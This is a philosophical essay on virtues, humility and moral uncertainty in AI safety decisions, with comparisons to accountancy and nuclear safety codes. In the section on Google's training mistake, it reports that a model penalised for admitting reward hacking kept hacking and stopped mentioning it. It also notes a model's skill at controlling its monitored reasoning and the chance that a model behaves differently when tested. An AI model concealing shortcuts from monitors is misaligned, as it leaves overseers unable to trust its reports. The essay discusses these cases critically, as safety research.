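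Even a very small credence can change the decision. Suppose the team gives a credence of 0.001 to a third view, on which any release scores −10,000. This lowers the expected score of both kinds of release by about 10 points, so withholding scores highest. Giving the same credence to another view, on which withholding scores −10,000, would cancel the effect. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that the method inherits this problem from expected value theory, where remote possibilities with enormous stakes can dominate a decision. The team could ignore credences below some threshold, but any threshold looks arbitrary, and small risks add up over many releases. The team therefore has to judge which remote moral possibilities to include in the calculation.

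The list of options matters just as much, because the formula ranks only the options that someone has already thought of. If nobody had thought of staged release, withholding would have won by 0 to −2. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) points out that moral uncertainty can be a reason to develop new options, especially ones that people can adjust as they learn more. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with one of their methods for views that only rank options. In a case about a runaway train, the method recommends diverting the train if the switch moves only one way, but doing nothing if the switch can move either left or right with the same effect.

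Finally, the team has to choose a decision rule. Van de Poel applied six rules to the same three moral views in an invented decision about a Covid-19 lockdown. Full lockdown, partial lockdown and no lockdown each ranked first under at least one rule. The choice of rule also changes the answer in the release example. Following the likelier view means releasing now, maximising expected choiceworthiness means a staged release, and avoiding the worst possible score means withholding. A team unsure which rule is right could assign credences to the rules, but then it would need another rule to combine them. Some philosophers think this regress is fatal to the whole project. Others have shown that the answers converge under fairly strong assumptions, which may not hold for a real team.

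Van de Poel's main complaint is that the method cannot justify a decision to the people whom the decision puts at risk. They deserve moral reasons, and a government that said only that full lockdown had scored highest would sound technocratic. This complaint seems a little too strong, because the release team could explain that a staged release brings much of the benefit while exposing far fewer people, which is a good reason. But if someone asked why the team had not given view B's objection five times the weight, the team would need a moral argument for its choice of k. Van de Poel prefers deliberation, in which people together weigh the reasons behind different moral views and revise their principles and judgements until they fit. Deliberation relies more on the participants' judgement than the formula does, though the participants need not all be developers.

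### Why rules run out

A detailed enough set of rules might tell the team how to choose these numbers, but McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that no set of rules could capture everything a good person knows about how to act. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, but must also recognise when sparing someone's feelings would be wrong because somebody else has a right that matters more. Such considerations can combine in unlimited ways, and no ranking drawn up in advance will suit every combination. However subtle the code, its author will eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. This can happen without the author changing their mind, because the code never fully captured what they thought.

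According to McDowell, a good person sees which fact in a situation is the important one. Someone who skips a party to comfort a friend has noticed both the party and the friend's distress, and sees that the distress is what matters. Similarly, a good reviewer reading a safety report that mentions a missed deadline and an unexplained test result would focus on the test result.

McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always decides by weighing considerations. He thinks that in some situations one consideration "silences" the others, so that they no longer count as reasons. In the formula, by contrast, every score affects the total. McDowell seems right about some cases, such as a developer who finds that a colleague has altered a test result and should not weigh honesty against the launch date at all. But silencing doesn't seem to occur in most release decisions, where the benefit to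 users is still a reason to release even if the team decides against it.

McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to show that judgement can be rational, not arbitrary, without a complete rule behind it. A pupil told to keep adding 2 reaches 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that this is the same thing as before. No finite set of examples rules out the pupil's reading, and people avoid it because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic relies on such a shared sense, relying on one does not discredit moral judgement. But almost everyone agrees about how to add 2, whereas Amazon and the ACLU disagreed about what made face recognition safe, so the argument provides no assurance about the judgement of any particular team.

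The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics adds some historical support. Moral theorists once hoped for a code that would settle every case and that even someone without virtue could apply correctly. As medical ethics grew in the 1960s and 1970s, more and more of them agreed on general rules but still took opposite sides on controversial issues.

McDowell's conclusion leaves room for rules that state what always counts against an action but aren't meant to settle every case, and for a few rules without exceptions, such as a ban on falsifying results. A rule that is occasionally wrong may also be safer than the unaided judgement of a team working to a deadline. McDowell also assumes that someone who disagrees about a hard case has failed to see something, an assumption that fails when two options are on a par.

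### Guidance for someone who is unsure

Critics reply that when no rule covers a case, virtue ethics can only advise people to do what a virtuous person would do. That advice is little use to a developer if neither they nor their colleagues know what a virtuous person would do.

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argues that virtue ethics has plenty of rules, which the encyclopedia entry calls "v-rules". Each virtue gives an instruction, such as to do what is honest, and each vice gives a prohibition. The prohibitions are more useful because there are so many words for vices. A developer can ask whether it would be irresponsible to skip a test, or arrogant to ignore the one reviewer with a background in biology.

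This is an effective answer to the charge that virtue ethics offers no guidance. It is less useful to the team with three options. The entry's long list of vices includes being "incautious", which would count against releasing now, and being "unenterprising", which would count against withholding. To know which vice applies, the team must already have judged whether the risk is worth taking. V-rules are more useful for guiding how the team reaches its decision. They rule out hiding the bad test result or blaming a junior colleague for it, and views A and B would probably agree on both.

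A related objection, which the entry credits to Johnson, is that imperfect people sometimes ought to do things that a virtuous person would never need to do. An engineer who tends to give way to senior colleagues would do well to write down a verdict on the test results before hearing theirs. A more courageous engineer would not need this precaution, so someone who only imitated the courageous engineer would miss it. Advocates of virtue can accommodate this by asking what a virtuous person would advise rather than do, but the engineer then needs an adviser, or enough self-knowledge to work out that advice alone.

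### When virtues conflict

Virtues can also seem to conflict. Suppose a junior engineer suspects that a team of biologists has misread a test. Humility seems to favour deferring to the biologists, while willingness to challenge favours speaking up.

McDowell would say the conflict is only apparent. Real kindness includes knowing when a right matters more than someone's feelings, so nobody can be fully kind without also being fair, and the same goes for every other pair of virtues. On this view, the names of the virtues refer to different aspects of one complex sensitivity. The engineer's case fits this view quite well, because asking the biologists to explain their reading is both humble and challenging, and it conflicts only with a caricature of either virtue.

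A harder case is a company that finds a weakness in its safeguards. It owes the public an honest account, but a full description would help attackers. The encyclopedia entry suggests part of an answer, because honesty gives a strong reason not to lie but a weaker reason to volunteer every truth. The company could announce the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. How much to withhold is still a matter of judgement, and sensible people could disagree.

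McDowell's reply also raises a problem for anyone who hopes to train these traits. If no virtue is complete without all the others, a course in humility cannot produce a fully humble engineer, and a company that wants one reliable trait has to develop the whole character. Most people would have the traits only in part, and partial virtues can conflict. For example, an engineer who has learned to defer but not when to object will stay silent in the meeting with the biologists.

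### Whether the uncertainty returns

Moral views also disagree about which traits are virtues, so a developer who turns to virtue because of moral uncertainty may face the same uncertainty again. The encyclopedia entry describes three accounts within virtue ethics alone. Virtues may be the traits that help their possessor flourish, the traits that make someone a good specimen of a human being, or the traits through which a person responds well to the demands of the world. For utilitarians, a virtue is roughly a trait with good consequences. People who hold different views might therefore disagree about whether a developer's trait is admirable boldness or recklessness.

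Some traits seem useful on almost any moral view, and openness to correction is a good candidate. Whatever people value, they can be wrong about the facts or about what their values imply, and someone who listens to objections will find more of these mistakes. A developer could therefore cultivate this trait without first deciding which moral view is right.

This reply has the same structure as a principle that MacAskill and colleagues call Dominance, which is that a person should prefer one option to another if it is better on some of the views they take seriously and no worse on the rest. Applying Dominance doesn't require an exchange rate between views, so if openness to correction were at least as good on every view and better on some, there would be no need to choose k.

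Suppose that, on a view that prizes decisive action, releasing a sound model is worth 10 and releasing a flawed one is worth −20, and that there is a 10% chance of a flaw that a critic could find. Releasing without listening to the critic is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Listening first, and withholding the model if the critic finds the flaw, is worth 9 minus the value lost to delay. Listening is therefore better as long as that loss is less than 2. Even people who hate delay have a reason to hear a quick objection, but they have much less reason to accept a six-month review.

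Two kinds of view that favour decisiveness are harder to reconcile with openness to correction. Some people admire resolve for its own sake and consider hesitation a fault even when it prevents a mistake. Others worry that openness lets in bad corrections along with good ones. They have a point, since if critics can talk a team out of a premature release, an impatient executive can also talk it out of a well-founded refusal. Once the team gives such views some credence, openness to correction does not strictly dominate, and the team still has to weigh them against the others.

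Most moral views still support some openness, but they disagree about how much. The case for a lot of openness in AI safety work depends partly on claims about the work itself: that mistakes are likely and hard to reverse, and that waiting usually does less harm than a mistake would. Someone who expects a competitor to release a more dangerous model next month will reject the last claim.

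## Which virtues have been proposed, and what humility requires

Most writers who recommend virtues to AI developers recommend several. Hagendorff proposed six in *AI virtues* (2020) and revised the framework in 2022. Justice, honesty, responsibility and care are the basic virtues, and prudence and fortitude help people act on them. Humility is missing, which is odd because safety work often depends on people knowing the limits of their knowledge.

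### Virtues derived from guidelines

Hagendorff started from the many ethics guidelines that companies, governments and scientific bodies had written for AI. Other researchers had surveyed these guidelines and ranked their principles by how often they appeared. For each principle, Hagendorff asked which character trait would make a developer likely to satisfy it without being told to. For fairness, the trait was justice, because a just developer would not want to build a system that discriminates. This reduced the principles to four traits. The other three are honesty, which covers transparency, explainability and admitting mistakes; responsibility, which covers accountability, accuracy and attention to long-term consequences; and care, which covers 19 entries, from safety and privacy to peace and liberty.

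Hagendorff translated principles into traits because principles seem to change little by themselves. Breaking a guideline usually has minor consequences or none, and he cites research in which ethical principles had no significant influence on developers' decisions. He adds that even ethics professors do not behave more ethically than other people. This is good evidence that knowing a principle is not enough, but weaker evidence for relying on virtue, since a well-motivated developer may still not know what to do. For example, a developer who badly wants a face recognition system to be fair may not know whether to equalise false matches or missed matches between groups.

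Even people who know what they value often fail to act on it. Psychologists call the limits responsible "bounded ethicality", and Hagendorff added prudence and fortitude to counter them. Some of these limits are internal biases. People tend to blame others for failures while taking credit for successes, and harm to outsiders troubles them less than harm to their own group. Prudence (Aristotle's practical wisdom, though here mostly noticing one's own biases) should catch such distortions by getting people to slow down and think. Other limits come from the situation, such as a deadline or colleagues who all agree. Fortitude, which is close to willingness to challenge, should help people resist these pressures. For example, an engineer with fortitude insists on a pilot test when a manager wants to release the product immediately.

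Because this derivation defines a trait as whatever makes people satisfy a principle, the trait cannot be clearer than the principle. Care, for example, covers both beneficence and consent. If some members of a release team emphasize a model's total benefit and others think it wrong to impose risks on people who never agreed to them, "care" describes both sides equally well, so it doesn't help the team decide.

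A list of virtues drawn from guidelines will also have the same gaps as the guidelines. Hagendorff himself complains that they concentrate on problems for which engineers already have technical solutions, and he acknowledges that African and South American countries hardly appear in them. Humility may be missing because guidelines mostly describe qualities a system should have, such as fairness and explainability, while humility is a quality of the people who judge whether the system has them.

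Prudence and honesty do part of what humility would do, because a prudent developer watches for their own biases and an honest one admits errors. But a team with no biases and no errors could still not know whether a yearly risk of one in a million is acceptable. Recognising that they don't know takes humility, and a list of virtues that omits humility gives them no reason to check.

### Longer and shorter lists

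Vallor's list, from *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), does include humility. She looked for what Aristotelian, Buddhist and Confucian ethics have in common, and asked what each shared virtue would mean in a society that technology keeps changing. *Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues* lists the twelve resulting virtues: honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and technomoral wisdom, which integrates the others.

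She defines humility as "a recognition of the real limits of our technological knowledge and ability", together with wonder at the universe's power to surprise people and a willingness to give up the blind faith that new technology leads to mastery. These limits are humanity's more than any one person's. A developer could be modest about their own talents and still lack this kind of humility, for instance by assuming that a later model will fix the problems this one causes.

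Vallor's twelve virtues are a lot to ask of an engineer. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* raises the question of whether they overlap, as empathy and care seem to. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Technology and the Virtues*, questions whether they are as new as Vallor suggests, because technology has always shaped how people exercise courage or industriousness, on farms as much as on airliners. If that is right, developers need familiar virtues and a good understanding of their tools. Vallor herself treats the list as provisional.

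Other proposals are shorter. Kampfe's *Virtues and Data Science* (2019) draws humility, rigor, honesty and compassion from interviews with six experts, including Vallor. Catapang's *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (2026) names honesty, humility and prudence, and defines humility as "acknowledging uncertainty in capabilities". Catapang turns these traits into procedures, such as ethics boards, standard documentation for each model, and numerical thresholds that a model must meet before it moves to the next stage. An engineer can comply with all of these without being humble. That may be an advantage, but then any benefit comes from the procedures, and the virtue only explains why someone wrote them.

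| Proposal | Where the list comes from | Traits | Humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | principles in AI ethics guidelines | justice, honesty, responsibility, care, prudence, fortitude | absent, partly covered by prudence and honesty |
| Vallor | Aristotelian, Buddhist and Confucian ethics | twelve "technomoral" virtues | limits of technological knowledge and control |
| Kampfe | six expert interviews | humility, rigor, honesty, compassion | knowing what one cannot measure or control |
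| Catapang | virtue ethics applied to AI development | honesty, humility, prudence | admitting uncertainty about what a model can do |

One response to the vagueness of virtue terms is to let developers decide what the terms mean. *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders and Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, 2025) reports a case study in which practitioners worked out together what it means in practice to be just, caring, honest or responsible, which are Hagendorff's four basic virtues. The discussion gave participants a more refined understanding of these virtues, but another company's staff might reach a different one, and the people a system affects would have reason to ask why they were not included.

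### What would decide between them

These lists rest on guidelines, traditions and interviews, and none of those shows that teams with the listed traits build safer systems. The choice also depends on which account of virtue one accepts. Besides the accounts that tie virtue to a person's own flourishing or to good consequences, Ohlhorst, in *Virtues for AI*, lists one that ties it to the harmony of a community. Willingness to challenge could fare differently under each. Reporting a dangerous fault may prevent harm, but it may also wreck an engineer's career and disturb the team. (One can answer that a life of cowardice is not flourishing, and that a team which hides faults has only the appearance of harmony.)

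Ohlhorst also distinguishes traits that count as virtues because they reliably produce good results from traits that count because of the motive behind them. The public has most reason to care about reliability, because people whom a model might harm want its faults found and care little whether the tester was public-spirited or ambitious. Motive matters when conditions change, because a tester who reports faults only when an auditor is watching will stop when the audit ends.

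A more practical test is to imagine a team with every trait on the list except one, and ask whether it would fail in a way the missing trait would have prevented. Humility does well on this test. A just, honest, caring and courageous team could sincerely declare an unsafe model safe because nobody had considered what the safety tests might miss. It is harder to think of a failure that only empathy would prevent in a team that already had care. The test supports a short list that includes humility, although its results depend on how well the person applying it can imagine failures.

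### Two accounts of humility

Philosophers disagree about what humility is, and two of their accounts are especially relevant to safety work. *Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly, Baehr and colleagues, 2017) defines it as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Owning a limitation involves believing that one has it, admitting it, taking it seriously, and regretting it without becoming hostile when it comes up. An engineer who knows a test is weak but changes the subject whenever someone mentions it meets only part of this definition.

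Roberts and Wood (2007), in *Intellectual Virtues*, explain humility mainly in terms of status. In their view, a humble person cares unusually little about seeming important, typically because they care much more about something else, such as finding the truth. Iris Murdoch held a related view and called humility "selfless respect for reality". *Coding with character*, a 2026 article on virtue ethics, uses Murdoch's idea of "unselfing", or turning attention away from oneself, to explain how data scientists might see the people affected by their work more justly.

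Each account has counterexamples. A researcher might own every limitation of a test because a reputation for candour helps with promotion, which satisfies the account based on limitations but hardly seems humble. Another might care nothing for reputation and still have no idea what the test leaves out. Safety work needs protection against both failures. A team has to notice the limits of its evidence, and concern for status is one of the main things that would stop it from acting on them, particularly when a senior colleague invented the weak test.

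The philosopher Julia Driver once defended a third view, that a modest person underestimates themselves. This would be a bad trait in an evaluator, because underrating a sound test leads to wrong decisions just as overrating a poor one does. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) separates humility from false modesty. It describes humility as holding a belief only as firmly as the conditions of the inference warrant, and says that humility "does not ask for more doubt". *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on language models, similarly describes humility as asserting no more than one's position supports.

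### Facts and values

Vallor told Kampfe that a data scientist needs "to know what you can't measure, what you can't control", which is humility about facts. Humility about values means recognising that one's view of what is good, fair or acceptable may be mistaken. People can have either without the other. For example, an evaluator might report a risk with careful error bars and then call it acceptable without noticing that this is a value judgement.

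The evidence of being wrong also differs. Someone who forecasts test results eventually learns how often they were right and can adjust their confidence, but nobody can score moral verdicts this way. The signs of moral error are less direct, such as disagreement from thoughtful people or finding that one's principles imply something one cannot accept. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points to two more: people often misjudge what will make them better off, and cultures revise their values over time.

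When two release plans are on a par, there may be no mistake to find. Humility about values then means accepting that the team may not have the right to choose between them.

*Positive Alignment* goes further, claiming that any framework that treats what is good for people as settled "will quickly become oppressive". This is too strong, since treating the wrongness of slavery as settled has oppressed nobody. The paper also acknowledges that some cultures denounce individual agency and free thinking, yet its own case for humility seems to rely on these values. A developer therefore cannot be equally humble about everything, and it would be a fault to be unsure whether to fake a safety result.

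### Measuring humility

A company that wanted to hire or promote humble people would need a way to recognise them. Psychologists have three main methods, and each has well-known weaknesses.

The easiest way to measure intellectual humility is a questionnaire. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse (2016), in *The Development and Validation of the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale*, offer 22 statements about, for example, openness to changing one's mind and respect for other people's viewpoints. But claiming to be very humble is not humble, and a person who is aware of their limits may give themselves a low score. Psychologists have also found that most people put themselves above 50 when they compare their own ethics with other people's on a scale from 0 to 100. Job applicants have a further reason to rate themselves highly.

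Behavioural tests avoid some of this. Researchers can check whether people claim to recognise invented terms, or whether their stated confidence matches their results. Suppose two reviewers estimate the chance that each of 100 safeguards will fail under attack, and 20 fail. One reviewer gives every safeguard a 20% chance. The other gives 80 safeguards a 5% chance, of which 4 fail, and the remaining 20 an 80% chance, of which 16 fail. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they gave a certain probability happened that often. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, is 0.16 for the first reviewer and 0.07 for the second, where lower is better. The second reviewer knows much more about safeguards, but the scores are no evidence that either is humbler. Tests of this kind also cannot measure humility about values, because there is no outcome to compare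 the answers with.

Colleagues can also rate one another's humility. *Expressed Humility in Organizations* (Owens, Johnson and Mitchell, 2013) presents a scale on which others judge whether a person sees themselves accurately, appreciates other people's strengths and is willing to learn. Colleagues notice much that a questionnaire misses, but they see only what the person shows them. They may mistake shyness or deference for humility, and may hesitate to give their own manager a low rating. If the whole team is overconfident, its members will probably find one another's confidence reasonable.

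The record of people's safety work may be a better source than any of these. It could include the predictions they wrote down before a test and what they did when the result contradicted them. Such a record is slow to build up, and people who know it counts towards promotion will learn to make it look good.

### What humility changes in safety work

Humility should show in how people report results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping capable AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values. Nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. A separate audit of eight papers gave scores close to zero for structured records of uncertainty. Navaie coded the ten papers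 alone and is still collecting the full sample, so the exact shares mean little. The contrast between discussing limitations and citing outside tests is still informative, because writing a paragraph on limitations is much easier for an author than inviting someone else to test the claim.

Navaie's treatment of the zero is a good example of careful reporting. Finding no cases in ten papers does not show that the practice never occurs. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, puts the upper limit of the plausible rate after no cases in n trials at z² / (n + z²), where z² is about 3.84 for 95% confidence. For ten papers, this gives 27.8%. The same arithmetic applies to a model that behaves well in every test. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit is still about 0.38%, or up to 3,800 failures in a million uses. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not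 behave differently when tested.

Uncertainty also tends to disappear as results pass from one team to another. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* recommends carrying it forward at each stage instead of "laundering" it. Suppose a safety conclusion depends on four independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true: the test measures the right ability, the testers drew out the model's full ability, the assumed attacker is realistic, and the safeguards work. The chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each team passes on only its conclusion, an executive at the end of the chain may think the figure is 90%.

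Some limits cannot go into a report because nobody has thought of them yet. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors that reasoning for signs of trouble. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. A humble team would expect more such surprises and keep testing after release.

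Humility should also affect whose objections a team seeks. The developers Griffin and colleagues interviewed usually took ethical problems to a trusted colleague, who is likely to share their assumptions. A team with doubts about facts needs to hear from people with different expertise and no stake in the launch. If the doubts are about values, it needs to hear from those who would bear the risk, including people whom engineers are tempted to dismiss as rare exceptions. DJ Patil, the former US chief data scientist, told Kampfe that these "edge cases" are real people.

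Michael Kevane, an economist whom Kampfe interviewed, observed that data scientists who get a surprising result tend to keep changing the work until it gives the answer they expected. A safety team can do this without being dishonest, by checking alarming results more closely than reassuring ones. Deciding on the checks before seeing the result would help prevent this.

Finally, humility gives a team reason to prefer decisions that it can reverse. Navaie argues that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when its failure would be severe and irreversible. For example, a company can withdraw a model that it hosts on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) after people have downloaded them. Suppose that publishing the weights is worth 10 if the model is sound and −60 if it has a serious flaw, while hosting it is worth 8 if it is sound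 and −5 if it is flawed. If p is the probability of a flaw, the expected values are 10 − 70p for publishing and 8 − 13p for hosting. Publishing is better only if p is below about 3.5%, so the team would have to be more than about 96.5% sure that the model is sound. Teams that have never checked their calibration have little basis for such confidence.

### How humility goes wrong

Whitcomb and colleagues describe servility, the fault of excess, as paying too much attention to one's limitations and neglecting one's strengths. An outside tester makes this mistake if they find a way around a safeguard but say nothing because they assume the company's experts already know about it. The account based on status helps to explain servility, because a servile person is often very concerned with what important people think of them. Caring less about status would make it easier both to admit an error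 and to point one out. Organisations may tend to praise humility in junior staff and decisiveness in executives, which is a mistake because executives' errors do more damage.

Another danger is paralysis. Navaie advises scrutinising every safety claim "as though it were false", but also accepts that no finite set of tests could establish that a general-purpose system is safe. A team that followed the advice without accepting this limit would never finish testing. Deciding to wait can also be wrong, for the same reasons as deciding to release. The team can avoid paralysis by agreeing beforehand what evidence would be enough, then acting once it has that evidence, even though some doubt remains.

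Developers can also use humble language in place of humble conduct. A company might say that safety is difficult and nobody has all the answers, and then do what it had already planned. Such statements are hard to criticise because they are usually true. Critics can instead ask which decision would have been different without the uncertainty. For example, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Fable 5.1 had not reached its higher threshold for weapons risk, but the phrase alone did not show whether the doubt had affected the safeguards or only the wording. People who oppose a release can make the same mistake if they use "we don't understand these systems well enough" to justify refusing to look at any evidence.

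### Google's training mistake

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes an error in one of the company's own training runs. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Reward hacking is when a model takes shortcuts to get a high score in training without doing the task properly. The penalty made the model less likely to mention shortcuts but did not stop it from taking them.

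According to figures Cheng quotes from the accompanying safety report, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the answers associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

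This looks like the honesty Hagendorff has in mind, which includes acknowledging mistakes so that others can learn from them. Google's staff admitted the error, measured its effect and compared it with another run, so other laboratories that could make the same error can now see what it does.

But Google risked little by admitting this. The figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so no customer had a grievance. The finding also supports Google's existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The disclosure appeared in the long *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has a section for each major risk and an alignment assessment that covers cheating and "specification gaming", so its writers had a place for such a finding and were probably expected to fill it. Self-interest could also explain the candour. Hagendorff argues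 in a preprint that the public will quickly forgive the mistakes of developers with a reputation for virtue, which gives a company a reason to seek that reputation whether or not its staff are virtuous.

Reporting practice therefore explains the disclosure at least as well as character does. This may be good news for the public, because a practice can continue after the people who started it leave. But a template with a heading for cheating does not determine what is reported there. Someone had to notice the misdirected penalty, tell colleagues about it and decide that an old, minor run was worth analysing. Those people may have shown both honesty and humility, but outsiders cannot see whether they did. A disclosure that hurt Google would be better evidence of character, such as reporting a serious error in a model already on sale before anyone else had found it, or publishing a result that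 counted against a policy it wanted to keep.

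## How professions define the duty to challenge

Someone at Google had to tell colleagues about the misdirected penalty before anyone could measure its effect. Older professions have tried to make such candour a duty by setting out in writing when a person should question a decision. Accountancy is the most useful case for the debate about virtue because its international code of ethics includes a character trait in a professional standard.

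### Strength of character

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that national professional bodies adopt or use as the basis for their own. Its five principles are integrity, objectivity, competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour. In the current edition, IESBA (2025) describes integrity as dealing fairly, telling the truth and having "the strength of character to act appropriately", even under pressure or when doing so might harm the accountant or the organisation. Acting appropriately means standing one's ground in dilemmas and difficult situations, or challenging others "as and when circumstances warrant".

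This definition describes willingness to challenge fairly well. Like Aristotle's mean, it allows for excess as well as deficiency, since an accountant who disputes every invoice is not showing strength of character. But it does not explain which circumstances warrant a challenge, so an accountant who is unsure whether to object still needs practical wisdom to decide.

The passage also has less force than it seems to. The code marks its requirements with an R and its explanatory "application material" with an A. Accountants must consider the application material, but it imposes no obligation by itself. The main requirement on integrity is to be straightforward and honest, and strength of character appears only in the explanation beneath it. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW, 2025) passed over this distinction when it told its members that accountants are "now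 required to have" strength of character. A disciplinary committee could presumably use the passage to interpret integrity, but would struggle to find against an accountant for weak character alone.

A related rule is much easier to enforce. Accountants must not knowingly be associated with a report that they believe contains a materially false or misleading statement, or that misleads by omitting required information. If they discover such an association later, they must take steps to end it. Suppose a finance manager knows that the sales figures in an annual report include cancelled orders. Applying the rule requires only establishing what the manager knew and did about it, not assessing the manager's character.

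### How the board chose its words

IESBA's *Revisions to the Code to Promote the Role and Mindset* (2020) describes how the board arrived at this wording. After several years of calls for accounting standards to address professional scepticism more fully, the board asked in 2018 whether every accountant should have to exercise it. It published a draft in July 2019 and received 46 comment letters from regulators, professional bodies, firms and others. All 16 board members present approved the revisions in June 2020, and they took effect at the end of 2021.

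The draft referred to the "determination to act appropriately". Respondents generally supported the idea, but some thought "fortitude", "courage of conviction" or "strength of character" was more accurate. Others doubted that the wording would stop a well-meaning accountant from "giving in" to pressure. The board chose "strength of character" because it thought a person needs this quality to have that determination.

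With this change, the board moved from describing an attitude to describing a virtue, since a person can be determined on one occasion, but strength of character is a settled disposition. This did not answer the respondents who worried about accountants giving in. An accountant who yields to a forceful chief executive is unlikely to hold out just because the code uses a stronger term.

The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) already had its own term, "moral courage". ICAS's *What is moral courage?* explains that the institute kept the term in its code as an "enabler" alongside the international wording, which it thinks expresses substantially the same idea.

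The board's draft also included a more controversial requirement that accountants behave consistently with the profession's responsibility to act in the public interest. Some respondents objected that this placed a personal duty on each accountant, which would put individuals in "an impossible position". They argued that the public interest is the responsibility of the whole profession, and that its members meet it by following the letter and spirit of the code. A few wanted the text to go further and name the individual's responsibility explicitly. A task force suggested a compromise that would only require accountants to "consider" the profession's responsibility. The board's oversight body and several members of its advisory group thought this too weak, and the board kept its original wording.

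The objection is stronger than this outcome suggests. IESBA declined to define the public interest, noting that earlier attempts had failed and that the definition depends on many factors, some of them country-specific. It also dropped the phrase "ethical values" from the draft after respondents asked what it meant. Accountants therefore have to serve a standard that the board could not state, which leaves them normatively uncertain and may leave some questions without an answer. However, the code encourages accountants to consult a professional or regulatory body if they believe that following a requirement would harm the public interest. It is not obvious whom an AI developer in the same position would consult.

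### The inquiring mind and professional scepticism

Accountants can only challenge a figure if they notice something is wrong with it, so a separate provision requires them to have "an inquiring mind" whenever they look for threats to the five principles. They must consider where information comes from and whether it is relevant and sufficient, and stay alert to the need for further investigation or other action. IESBA suggests asking, for example, whether the source has an interest in the result and whether the information could support a different reasonable conclusion.

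Accountants have a stronger duty to challenge in audits, reviews and other assurance work, where outsiders rely on their independent opinion. In this work they must exercise professional scepticism, which includes critically assessing evidence. For example, an accountant drawing up a company's budget should notice a missing invoice and ask about it, but an auditor should also test the explanation.

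Some respondents to the 2019 draft thought that an inquiring mind was too low a standard, because any skilled worker can have one, whereas accountants have a responsibility to challenge what they are told. They preferred terms such as "questioning mind" or "professional challenge". The board kept "inquiring mind" but deleted the words "critically evaluate" from its description, because using them alongside "further investigation" might cause confusion. The final text mentions a critical assessment of evidence only as part of professional scepticism. When Gareth Brett of ICAEW explained the difference between an inquiring mind and professional scepticism to members in 2025, he described an inquiring mind as "critically evaluating information encountered". Ordinary members are probably no more able to keep to the distinction than the people who teach it.

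The distinction is still useful for AI companies. A developer training a model is roughly like the accountant drawing up the budget, and someone who tests a colleague's model before release is closer to an auditor. Companies could reasonably expect more suspicion from the tester and tell both of them so in advance.

The same requirement includes a more practical test than asking what a virtuous person would do. Accountants must consider whether a "reasonable and informed third party", who need not be an accountant, would probably reach the same conclusion after weighing the same facts. The test is meant as a thought experiment, but a team that doubted its own answer could ask such a person. The test can expose a conclusion that appeals only to people whose bonuses depend on it, though it will not settle a hard choice between options that are on a par, because informed outsiders may also disagree.

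The code lists examples of bias, including groupthink and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily). Respondents proposed adding authority bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the views of people in charge, but the board decided that none of the suggested additions had enough value. The omission is surprising because authority bias seems especially relevant to anyone who has to stand their ground against a superior.

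### Enforcing the accountants' code

Accountants who identify a breach must assess how serious it is, do what they can about the consequences, and decide whether to report it to the people affected, a professional body or a regulator. The board depends on professional bodies and regulators to discipline accountants, and these bodies can adopt its revisions at very different times. In Britain, ICAS added the material on strength of character in January 2022 and ICAEW's version took effect in July 2025, so members of the two institutes had different texts for three and a half years.

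The code also limits where accountants can take a challenge. They may not disclose confidential information unless the client or employer authorises it, or they have a legal or professional duty or right to do so. An accountant whose manager ignores an objection can take it higher within the firm or refuse to be associated with the work, but needs one of these grounds to take it outside.

### The questioning attitude

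In nuclear power, the equivalent of the inquiring mind is a "questioning attitude". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, lists it as one of nine traits of a good safety culture. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines a trait as "a pattern of thinking, feeling, and behaving that emphasizes safety", particularly when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. This is close to Aristotle's idea of a virtue, except that organisations as well as people can have such traits.

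In the nuclear industry's definition, people with a questioning attitude "avoid complacency and continuously challenge existing conditions and activities" to find discrepancies that might lead to error. Accountants are expected to challenge others only when circumstances warrant it. The difference makes sense because the nuclear definition concerns conditions and activities rather than colleagues. A worker can keep rechecking a gauge without offending anyone or needing courage.

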